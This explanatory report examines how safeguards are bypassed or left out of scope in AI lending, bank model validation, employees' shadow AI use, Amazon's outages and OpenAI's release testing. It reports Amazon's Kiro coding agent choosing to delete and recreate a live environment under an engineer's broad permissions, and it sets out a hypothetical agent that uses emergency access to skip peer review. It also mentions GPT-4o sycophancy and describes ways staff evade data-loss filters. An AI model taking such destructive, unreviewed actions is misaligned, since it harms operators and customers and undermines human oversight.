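The German bank's officers bypassed a rating system that worked, whereas Earnest, a US student loan company, allegedly used a system that nobody had checked for discrimination.

In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about how it made and refinanced student loans. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), Earnest used AI models to decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk of unfair harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

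ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a three-stage algorithmic process that Earnest had used since 2014. Its "knockout rules", one of which concerned immigration status, rejected some applicants early. A good score cannot help an applicant whom these rules reject, so testing only the scoring model would miss the rules, much as a bias audit in New York can miss a filter that recruiters apply before the tool.

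The attorney general also objected to the model's use of the cohort default rate, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*. This rate is the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. It may help predict repayment, but using it means that two graduates with the same income and debts can get different scores because their colleges have different default rates.

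A model can produce a racial gap this way without any data on race. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from colleges with low default rates and 30% of applicants from colleges with high ones. If 30% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants went to the second group of colleges, the approval rates are:

- White applicants: (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 65%
- Black applicants: (0.4 × 80%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 50%

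The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 65, or 0.77, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. These are not Earnest's figures, but a bias test could have shown whether its model had a similar effect. The lender would then have had to decide whether the input improved predictions enough to justify keeping it, and whether other information could predict as well with less harm.

According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the state alleged that Earnest did not assess its models for discriminatory effects and did not properly oversee employees' overrides. The overrides could be a bypass, but the lack of assessment would be one only if Earnest had a rule requiring the assessment and found a way to avoid it. Otherwise, the safeguard was missing. Overrides also make a bias test of the model less informative, because a fair model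 can still lead to unfair lending if staff make exceptions mainly for one group.

No court ruled on these allegations, because the settlement took the place of a court order. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed system for governing its models. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, adds that the company must report regularly on its compliance. These reports give an outside body some chance of noticing if the new tests stop.

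The law firm Frost Brown Todd sees the case as part of a shift towards state enforcement as federal agencies do less. State enforcement matters more since the federal "effects test" for lending ended in April 2026. A lender in a state with a less active attorney general may now have little legal pressure to run the test.

### What US guidance asks of validators

JPMorgan's validators already had federal guidance on how to do their job when the CIO's new model was approved. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued it nine months earlier, in April 2011. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, covered the same three parts of validation as the 2026 version: design, outcomes and monitoring.

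Both versions also call for "effective challenge" by people with enough influence to get a model changed. JPMorgan's Model Review Group had the formal power to refuse approval, but it accepted a promise to fix the spreadsheets later. The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. The London Whale case supports the claim about rigour. It gives weaker support to the claim about position, because pressure from the unit that wanted the model may have made the review less rigorous.

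The 2026 guidance is looser than SR 11-7 in several ways:

- SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year. The new text lets the frequency depend on the model and its use.
- SR 11-7 noted that well-designed pay practices strengthen effective challenge. The new text mentions misaligned incentives between groups such as developers and validators, but not pay.
- The new text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually complex models.

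Although the new guidance is not enforceable, regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. By then the damage may have been done. The case for flexibility is reasonable, because a yearly review of a trivial model wastes time that validators could spend on an important one. But flexibility helps only if the bank classifies its models honestly.

The definition of a "model" is a bigger concern because it leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistical theory, and the faulty division would be covered as part of that model. But a bank that used knockout rules like Earnest's could argue that they fall outside the guidance. When the OCC (2026) adopted the new text, it also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

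The guidance still leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the regulators say they plan to ask for public information on how banks use both, which may influence later expectations.

Examiners have begun asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received suggested questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

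The most detailed federal document on these systems so far is a framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners on 4 November. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", and it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can ask whether a bank's language model has been independently tested, but the framework does not require such testing.

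The framework takes a more sensible approach to scope than the April guidance. It bases risk on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Under the April definition, the same agent might not count as a model.

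## Access restrictions: employees who use unapproved AI tools

An examiner can ask a bank only about the AI systems the bank knows it has. Employees in many industries also use AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice security specialists call "shadow AI". The loan officer who pasted the baker's bank statements into a personal chatbot account was doing this. This form of off-system use usually begins with someone trying to finish ordinary work.

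### Four controls and the ways round them

Suppose an engineer at a water company has to summarise a 60-page inspection report by five o'clock. Four controls limit how she can use AI to do it:

- An approved-tool list tells her which products she may use, in this case only Microsoft Copilot.
- A site block stops her laptop from connecting to other chatbots.
- A data-loss filter scans whatever leaves the laptop for card numbers, confidential markings or passages from known documents. It then warns her, alerts the security team or stops the transfer.
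- Permission levels determine which files she can open and whether she can install software.

The simplest way for an employee to get round the company's block and filter is to photograph a document with a phone and send the pictures to a chatbot over the mobile network, where those controls have no effect.

If a company has bought ChatGPT for its staff, it can't simply block the site, so an employee can still log in with a personal account. Any document she uploads then goes to an account that the company can neither inspect nor delete. Nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts, according to *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), a report from Akamai, which sells software for controlling such use.

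An employee may not have to evade the company's block to use an AI tool. An update might add a "summarise" button to document software that the company approved years ago. If she is senior enough, she might also ask for an exemption and get it.

### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the operators provide water and sewerage, ten energy and seven communications. The researchers work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the study.

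Most of the interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams, and only one worked mainly in security and risk. They mostly described what they had seen or suspected other people doing, so the study is better evidence of why staff use unapproved tools than of how many do. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" use them. Still, interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators called the practice common.

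Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations, prepare slides and help with code. They wanted to save time and meet deadlines, and the chatbots were free or cheap and already on their phones. The approved alternatives were often late, expensive or less capable. One operator still had databases from the 1980s, and others had to plan their spending four or five years ahead, which makes it hard to buy newly released products. Many employees regularly used chatbots before their employer had any policy on them.

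Managers also sent mixed signals. Some tolerated public chatbots until they could provide an official one, and staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. Some employers, including Amazon, have even set targets for AI use.

The interviewees knew of several incidents in which staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators to public tools, and in one case code that contained personal information. One operator's data-loss filter triggered more than 1,300 times in a month. No interviewee reported serious harm, and one called the incidents "real benign stuff".

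Some interviewees were a little too quick to consider a leak minor if it contained no customer data. Drawings of a pumping station contain none, but they would be useful to a saboteur. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also warn that each harmless incident makes the next one seem more acceptable. However, the interviewees saw no sign that staff had secretly deployed AI agents or used chatbots to control equipment.

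### Approved tools, approved data and unassessed uses

Some uses went unassessed even though the employee broke no access rule. One interviewee described staff using approved technology, and data they were allowed to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved".

Companies usually approve an AI tool and an employee's access to data separately. The security team checks whether the vendor stores data safely, and the permission system checks whether the employee may open a particular file. Neither check covers what the employee might learn by having the tool combine many files.

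One interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay. Suppose a planning file gives the salary budget of a four-person team as $400,000, and the staff directory shows that two members are on a grade with a fixed salary of $90,000. The third member, who is asking the AI the question, earns $100,000, so the fourth must earn $120,000. The employee was allowed to open both files and could always have done this subtraction, but only after finding the files among thousands of others. An AI assistant that searches everything the employee can open might find them and do the subtraction in seconds. The permission system would allow access to each file and record nothing unusual.

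Vendors create a similar gap when they add AI to software that a company already uses. Interviewees complained that vendors switched features on without asking, mentioned them in small print, or changed the underlying model whenever they liked. If a company assessed its document software in 2022 and the vendor added an assistant in 2026, the assessment does not cover the assistant. Treating the assistant as part of the approved product is exclusion from scope, though probably nobody at the company decided to exclude it.

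A company could close much of this gap by approving uses as well as products, for example by allowing the assistant to summarise inspection reports but not to search personnel files. That would add work for security teams, which already struggle to keep up with vendors' updates. Some operators chose an easier option and switched off only the riskiest features, such as those that let the software act on its own.

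### Administrators

Ordinary employees usually need an administrator's password to install a program. Administrators have the password because they maintain the computers. Interviewees said some administrators "can install anything" and put AI tools into use without seeking approval.

An administrator can also avoid external AI services entirely by downloading a free language model, running it on a company server and connecting it to internal documents, so that it looks up relevant passages before it answers. Because no data leave the company, the site block and the data-loss filter do not detect the system. At one operator, managers learned of such systems only when the staff who had built them wanted to share them with colleagues.

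A local system like this is safer than a public chatbot in one respect, because no outside company receives the documents. But if the administrator has connected it to every folder on the server, a colleague could ask it about files they have no permission to open. It may also keep no record of who asked what. Organisations may let technical staff approve their own tools because they are often best able to judge whether a tool is safe. Requiring a second administrator to approve each new installation would prevent this with little extra work.

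### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect US government networks and critical infrastructure. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. Politico cited four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The officials said that the uploads set off automated security alerts and led to a review by the department.

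DHS prohibited most of its employees from using ChatGPT, and CISA blocked it by default. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, confirmed to Hansen in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception* that Gottumukkala had an exemption. She said that he had permission to use the tool "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". In the statement Hansen quotes, she neither confirmed nor denied that Gottumukkala uploaded the documents, so the upload remains an allegation by unnamed officials.

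The two accounts also differ on dates. CISA said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception also given to some other employees. Politico reported alerts as late as the first week of August. The difference could matter because any use after the exception ended would have been unauthorised.

Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask whether the report was accurate. He also asked why Gottumukkala had needed the public version of ChatGPT, what limits applied, which documents he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The timing does not establish that he was moved because of his ChatGPT use.

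An exemption from a site block is an override, sometimes a sensible one. The head of a cybersecurity agency may have good reasons to try a tool that adversaries and other agencies are using. But he could have tried it with public documents, and permission to use a website need not include permission to upload restricted files to it. Once the block was lifted for him, the remaining safeguard was software that, if the officials' account is right, detected the documents and raised the alarm but apparently could not stop the uploads.

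### Senior staff and speed

Senior staff may be more willing than others to accept this kind of risk. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to prevent data theft, paid Sapio Research to survey 2,000 employees in November 2025, half in the UK and half in the US, at organisations with more than 500 employees. Among presidents and top executives, 69% believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents. The share was 37% among administrative staff and 38% among junior executives.

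The result is plausible, since executives answer for missed deadlines and can often get a rule waived. But the survey measured opinions and does not establish that executives leak more data. BlackFog's press release summarises the questions without printing them, and omits how many of the 2,000 respondents were executives.

Teramind's *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026) contains the same figures (69%, 66% and 37%) without naming the survey they came from. They appear to be BlackFog's results, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

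### How common unapproved use is

The best data on scale come from a university survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The samples matched each country's adult population by age, gender and region. More than 32,000 respondents were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for the survey, and the researchers say they worked independently. KPMG advises companies on AI, but it has less to gain from an alarming result than a company that sells monitoring software.

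*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44% of employees in the survey said their use of AI at work had broken their organisation's policies, and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. Almost half had uploaded sensitive company information, such as financial or customer data, to public tools.

The 44% doesn't exactly measure the use of unapproved tools, because an employee can break a policy with an approved tool, for instance by giving it forbidden data, or use a public chatbot without breaking any rule. Only two in five said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. People may also be reluctant to admit to breaking rules, even in an online survey.

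The vendors' surveys ask more directly about tools but have narrower samples:

| Survey | Who paid | Sample | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | 44% had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies |
| BlackFog | BlackFog | 2,000 employees of larger UK and US organisations | 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
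| Neon Cyber | Neon Cyber | 227 US knowledge workers | 39.6% had knowingly used AI tools their company had not approved |

The last row comes from Neon Cyber's *Concern to Control*, which draws on a May 2026 survey. The survey had only 227 respondents, so its figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The word "knowingly" may also have lowered the figure, because some employees don't know which tools their employer has approved. The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show a trend, but all three suggest that unapproved or improper use is common.

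The damage from shadow AI is harder to estimate. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was common. Some of that difference may have other causes, since a company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may be careless about security in general.

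### Blocking or supplying better tools

Some security managers want to block every unapproved AI tool, while others prefer to give staff a good approved one and monitor the rest.

The best evidence for blocking comes from the Australian study, where the only operator that reported no unapproved use had blocked public chatbots soon after ChatGPT became popular, before staff had grown used to them. All the operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, so even managers who disliked blocking in general accepted it for a tool they considered especially risky. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and a company in that position can't wait a year for a better product.

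Critics reply that blocking moves unapproved use to where the organisation cannot see it. Several interviewees expected staff to switch to their phones, and one pointed out that anybody can photograph a screen. The operator that saw no unapproved use would have seen none even if its staff had switched to their phones.

The effect of blocking public chatbots depends heavily on how many employees switch to devices the company doesn't filter. Suppose employees try to send 800 sensitive documents a month to public chatbots, and the company's filter stops half of them. The company then blocks the chatbots. Most employees give up, but some use their phones, where the filter doesn't work.

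| Policy | Documents sent | Stopped by the filter | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Filter and block | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Filter, block and a good approved tool | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The block reduces leaks by a quarter. But the security team's log falls from 400 incidents to none, and a manager who relied on it would think that the problem had gone away. In general, if the filter stops a share *c* of documents and a share *m* moves to phones after a block, the block reduces leaks only when

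*m* < 1 − *c*.

Blocking AI tools helps less when the filter is better. With a filter that stops 90% of documents, blocking would let more documents out than filtering if employees moved more than 10% of them to their phones.

Nobody has good data on *m*. Teramind reports that 48% of employees would keep using AI tools after an explicit ban, and concludes that prohibition alone only displaces the problem. If 48% of the documents moved to phones, the block in this example would barely help. But about half of the employees did not say they would continue using the tools, so the figure does not prove that bans fail. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software and warns that its figures may not be representative.

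The case for supplying approved tools is that most people who use unapproved ones just want to do their work. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if their employer offered no approved option. One infrastructure manager predicted that staff without tools would "find a way to get the tools".

Providing approved tools has not stopped staff from using unapproved ones either. Several Australian operators introduced Copilot but found that staff kept using public chatbots too, especially where Copilot lacked a feature they wanted. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. BlackFog found that 34% of its respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved, which suggests that some staff lacked a company account or found it inconvenient.

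Some operators combined the two approaches by supplying an approved tool first and restricting public ones afterwards. This order seems the most sensible because staff have less reason to use public tools on their phones once those are blocked at work. The company is still exposed while it chooses a product, so it also makes sense to block the riskiest tools immediately.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. A company with many offices could run one by supplying a good AI tool to every office, blocking public chatbots at a randomly chosen half, and comparing the results after six months. It would need an anonymous survey as well as its network logs, because the logs would not show chatbot use on employees' phones.

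## Software development: targets for AI use and code review at Amazon

Amazon wanted its engineers to use its own AI tools more, whereas many employers struggle to stop staff from using unapproved ones. Its leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. One of these tools, Kiro, is a coding agent, so it can make changes to a computer system as well as write code. In early 2026 the Financial Times linked several Amazon outages to the company's AI tools, but Amazon disputes much of that reporting.

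### Two safeguards before a change goes live

Suppose an engineer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates postage. A mistake can harm customers only once she moves the code from her laptop into "production", the live system, so software teams usually have two safeguards before this step.

One safeguard is peer review, in which a colleague reads and approves a change to the code. The engineer who wrote the change knows what she meant it to do, so she can easily overlook what it actually does. A colleague might notice that the code charges nothing for parcels over 10 kilograms. Peer review also makes it harder for a single dishonest employee, or a thief with a stolen password, to damage the system.

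The other safeguard is limited permissions. The engineer's account can change the postage code but cannot delete the customer database. If her reviewer misses a mistake, these limits reduce the damage the change can do, which engineers call its "blast radius".

A coding agent can escape both safeguards if it works through an engineer's account. Imagine that a senior engineer may change production without review in an emergency, because at three in the morning there may be nobody awake to approve a repair. One afternoon she asks an agent to fix a minor fault:

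1. The agent runs under her account, so the permission system treats its actions as hers.
2. It decides that the quickest repair is to delete a damaged part of the system and rebuild it.
3. Her emergency access allows the deletion and skips the review, so no colleague sees the plan.

The company gave her this access assuming she would rarely use it and would think hard before deleting anything. The agent might ask her to confirm each step, but she would then be the only person checking work she had requested.

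### The December outage

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, apparently had a similar incident in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with it told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

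The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) adds that a configuration error had given Kiro broader access than intended.

Amazon replied in February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

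The two accounts agree that the access was too broad, and differ mainly over what to call the cause. Both the access and the tool may have contributed, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, but a careful engineer working by hand with the same permissions might not have deleted it. Although people also delete things by mistake, as Amazon says, agents might do so more often when they have the same access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

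Amazon's new safeguards are fairly consistent with its claim of user error, since peer review is a sensible remedy when one engineer has too much access. The Decoder thinks the safeguards and the claim are hard to reconcile. The safeguards are less consistent with the idea that a single setting was wrong, because Amazon could have fixed that by correcting the setting.

If an administrator accidentally gave the engineer the wrong permissions, the outage began with a technical defect. If AWS had instead decided that an agent counts as part of its operator and so needs no separate approval, that would be exclusion from scope. Amazon's internal report on the outage might show which happened, but the company never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

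Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's February statement called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The company also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies could be true if only an internal system failed, but they leave it unclear what happened.

### The March outages and the disputed approval rule

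The next outages affected many more people, with four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that the longest, on 5 March 2026, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

A document prepared for a meeting the following Tuesday listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion could have hidden an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

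The Financial Times reported that Amazon would introduce a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies having such a rule (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a March statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This could be automation bias, but Amazon did not say whether the engineer had any reason to doubt the advice.

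Other reports describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. As described, these requirements apply to any change to the covered systems, whether or not AI helped, so Amazon could have introduced them and still truthfully denied having a special approval rule for AI.

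Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Treadwell's reasons for the tighter controls included staff bypassing authorisation requirements. If accurate, this is the clearest bypass in Amazon's case, and it did not depend on AI, since an engineer can release unapproved code without an agent's help.

The public record establishes that AI tools played some part in one outage in December and one in March, because Amazon accepts that they did. It does not establish that AI-written code brought down the retail site, and it contains no evidence that the 80% goal led any particular engineer to skip a check.

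### Reviewer hours and faster code

A second approval is useful only if the reviewer has time to read the change. Suppose the ten engineers on a team each spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code, or 3,000 minutes in total. An AI tool then raises the team's output from 100 changes a week to 250, and after an outage the company asks for two reviews of each change.

| | Changes per week | Reviews per change | Minutes per review |
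|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| With the AI tool | 250 | 1 | 12 |
| With the AI tool and a second review | 250 | 2 | 6 |

In general,

minutes per review = *T* ÷ (*n* × *r*),

where *T* is the total review time in minutes, *n* is the number of changes and *r* is the number of reviews per change.

Two six-minute reviews may find fewer mistakes than one 12-minute review, because each reviewer must first work out what the change is for. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the team can give 100 changes one careful review each, and the other 150 have to wait. A manager who sees the queue growing will be tempted to ask for faster approvals, and peer review can then become a formality even though the written rule stays the same.

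The team could avoid this by using the time it saves on writing code to review it. Giving every change one 30-minute review would take each engineer 12.5 hours a week instead of five. Two reviews per change would take 25 hours, which would use up much of the AI tool's benefit.

AWS has warned customers about this problem in a blog post titled "Your AI Coding Assistants Will Overwhelm Your Delivery Pipeline". PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon wanted more oversight from fewer people. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so they may not have reduced review hours much. Amazon's statements do not include how long reviewers spend on a change.

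### Leaderboards and token counts

Amazon's 80% goal was one of several ways technology companies measured their staff's use of AI. Many companies counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Staff soon had a word, "tokenmaxxing", for running up the count on purpose.

Amazon managers used a system called Clarity to see how often employees used AI tools, and the company considered this in personnel evaluations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. A leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their activity on Kiro. Some had agents do pointless tasks to raise their rank, which increased the company's computing costs (The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

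Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. A spokesperson said a group of employees had built it informally and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake" (Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard, telling staff to stop "tokenmaxxing" AI* (2026)). This is a fair defence of the leaderboard but a weaker defence of the wider system, because managers were responsible for the 80% goal and the evaluations.

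An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be*). Meta staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the heaviest user accounted for about 280 billion of them, according to SemiAnalysis. That is roughly 400 times the average. Some employees reportedly told agents to make meaningless code changes to raise their totals (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down days after The Information*). The creator took the leaderboard down within days of the first press report.

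The cost has since led some companies to limit AI use. SemiAnalysis reports that Uber used up its annual budget for two AI coding tools in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month unless the company approved more.

### A field study of usage targets

These reports show that some employees inflate their numbers, but not how many do so or what happens when a company relaxes its target. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) answers both questions for a large medical-device company in China, called MedTech Corp. in the paper.

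On 1 March 2025, the company gave its office and sales staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required all of them, roughly 5,000 employees, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target received a warning the first time, and repeat offenders faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

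By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. Many of them were clearly aiming for 200 queries a month. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the full text of every query, and 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

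A language model sorted the queries by relevance, and its labels agreed well with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. But the true share of wasted queries may be higher, because an employee who typed a new, sensible question and ignored the answer would still count as a productive user.

In July, after staff complained about the time the queries took, headquarters cut the target to 100. Some branches read the memo announcing the cut as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 kept the old target through December, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

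They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly queries per employee fall from 120 to 80 in branches that switch, and from 120 to 110 in branches that don't. The lower target then accounts for a fall of 30, because the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their trends before the switch were similar. The actual estimates were:

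| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of lowering the target |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (a fall of 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| New, work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% |

The company therefore had no reason to want about 90% of the lost queries. The estimate for work-related queries is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about six. Employees who had previously stayed close to 200 queries made fewer of both kinds. Among the others, work-related queries rose and wasted ones fell, so their total hardly changed.

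The sales result is the most striking and the least certain. It comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, though it held up when the researchers left out any one branch. The time saved seems too small to explain it. If a throwaway query takes two minutes, making 29 fewer saves about an hour a month, well under 1% of working time. The end-of-month rush to meet the target may have distracted salespeople as they were trying to close deals, but Gong and colleagues could not test this.

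### Measuring use and measuring results

The study is good evidence against treating AI use as a measure of success, because use fell by 30% while sales rose. It is weaker evidence against having any target, because the company introduced the 200-query rule everywhere at once, which left no comparison group, and the rule may well have persuaded reluctant staff to try a useful tool. The study also compared only two targets, and the best one might be 50 or 130.

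Amazon has moved in the same direction. In an October 2026 memo, it told its engineers that it is best to measure long-term outcomes (Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Amazon confirms in the memo that it had sometimes used token counts and adoption rates instead. It calls such measures "deeply flawed", but defends them on the grounds that they correlate well with the results that matter. Even if that is true, it may be a poor reason to reward them. Good teams may simply adopt new tools earlier, and the correlation will weaken once people start running pointless tasks to raise their scores, as the multitask model of incentives in economics predicts.

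None of this directly shows how usage targets affect safeguards. Gong and colleagues did not observe whether employees checked the assistant's answers, made more mistakes or skipped required steps. They studied questions to a chatbot, and a pointless question mostly wastes the time of the person who asks it. A pointless code change can also waste a reviewer's time. If 50 of the 250 weekly changes in the earlier example were made only to raise usage figures, they would take up ten of the team's 50 review hours. Without them, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each remaining change instead of 12.

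## Model releases: safety testing and launch decisions at OpenAI

Nobody can predict how a language model will answer a question by reading the billions of numbers inside it, so AI developers test a new model by using it and then decide whether it behaves well enough to release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a detailed account of a release decision that went wrong even though some of its testers had noticed a problem.

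### From trained model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed changes to ChatGPT's models at the time. The process had roughly five parts:

1. Automated evaluations: staff run the model on fixed sets of questions that measure its maths, coding, conversation and personality.
2. Expert testing: experienced model designers spend a long time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
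3. Safety evaluations: staff check whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answers questions about topics such as suicide. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tests for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
4. A user trial: a small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it. This is known as an A/B test.
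5. A launch decision: OpenAI weighs the results and releases the model or holds it back.

Only some of these checks could stop a launch. A model that helped malicious users could fail its safety evaluation. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but used those results mostly to track progress. The expert testers gave their impressions, which decision-makers could weigh as they liked.

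For the most severe risks, OpenAI has a separate set of rules called the Preparedness Framework, the kind of document that California now requires large developers to publish. Under the April 2025 version, internal safety specialists make a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. This gives stop authority to the committee but not to the specialists. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This would be retuning, though unusually open, because OpenAI must announce the change.

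The framework covers a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It had little bearing on the update OpenAI released later that month.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the main models in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company regularly adjusted the model's personality and expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

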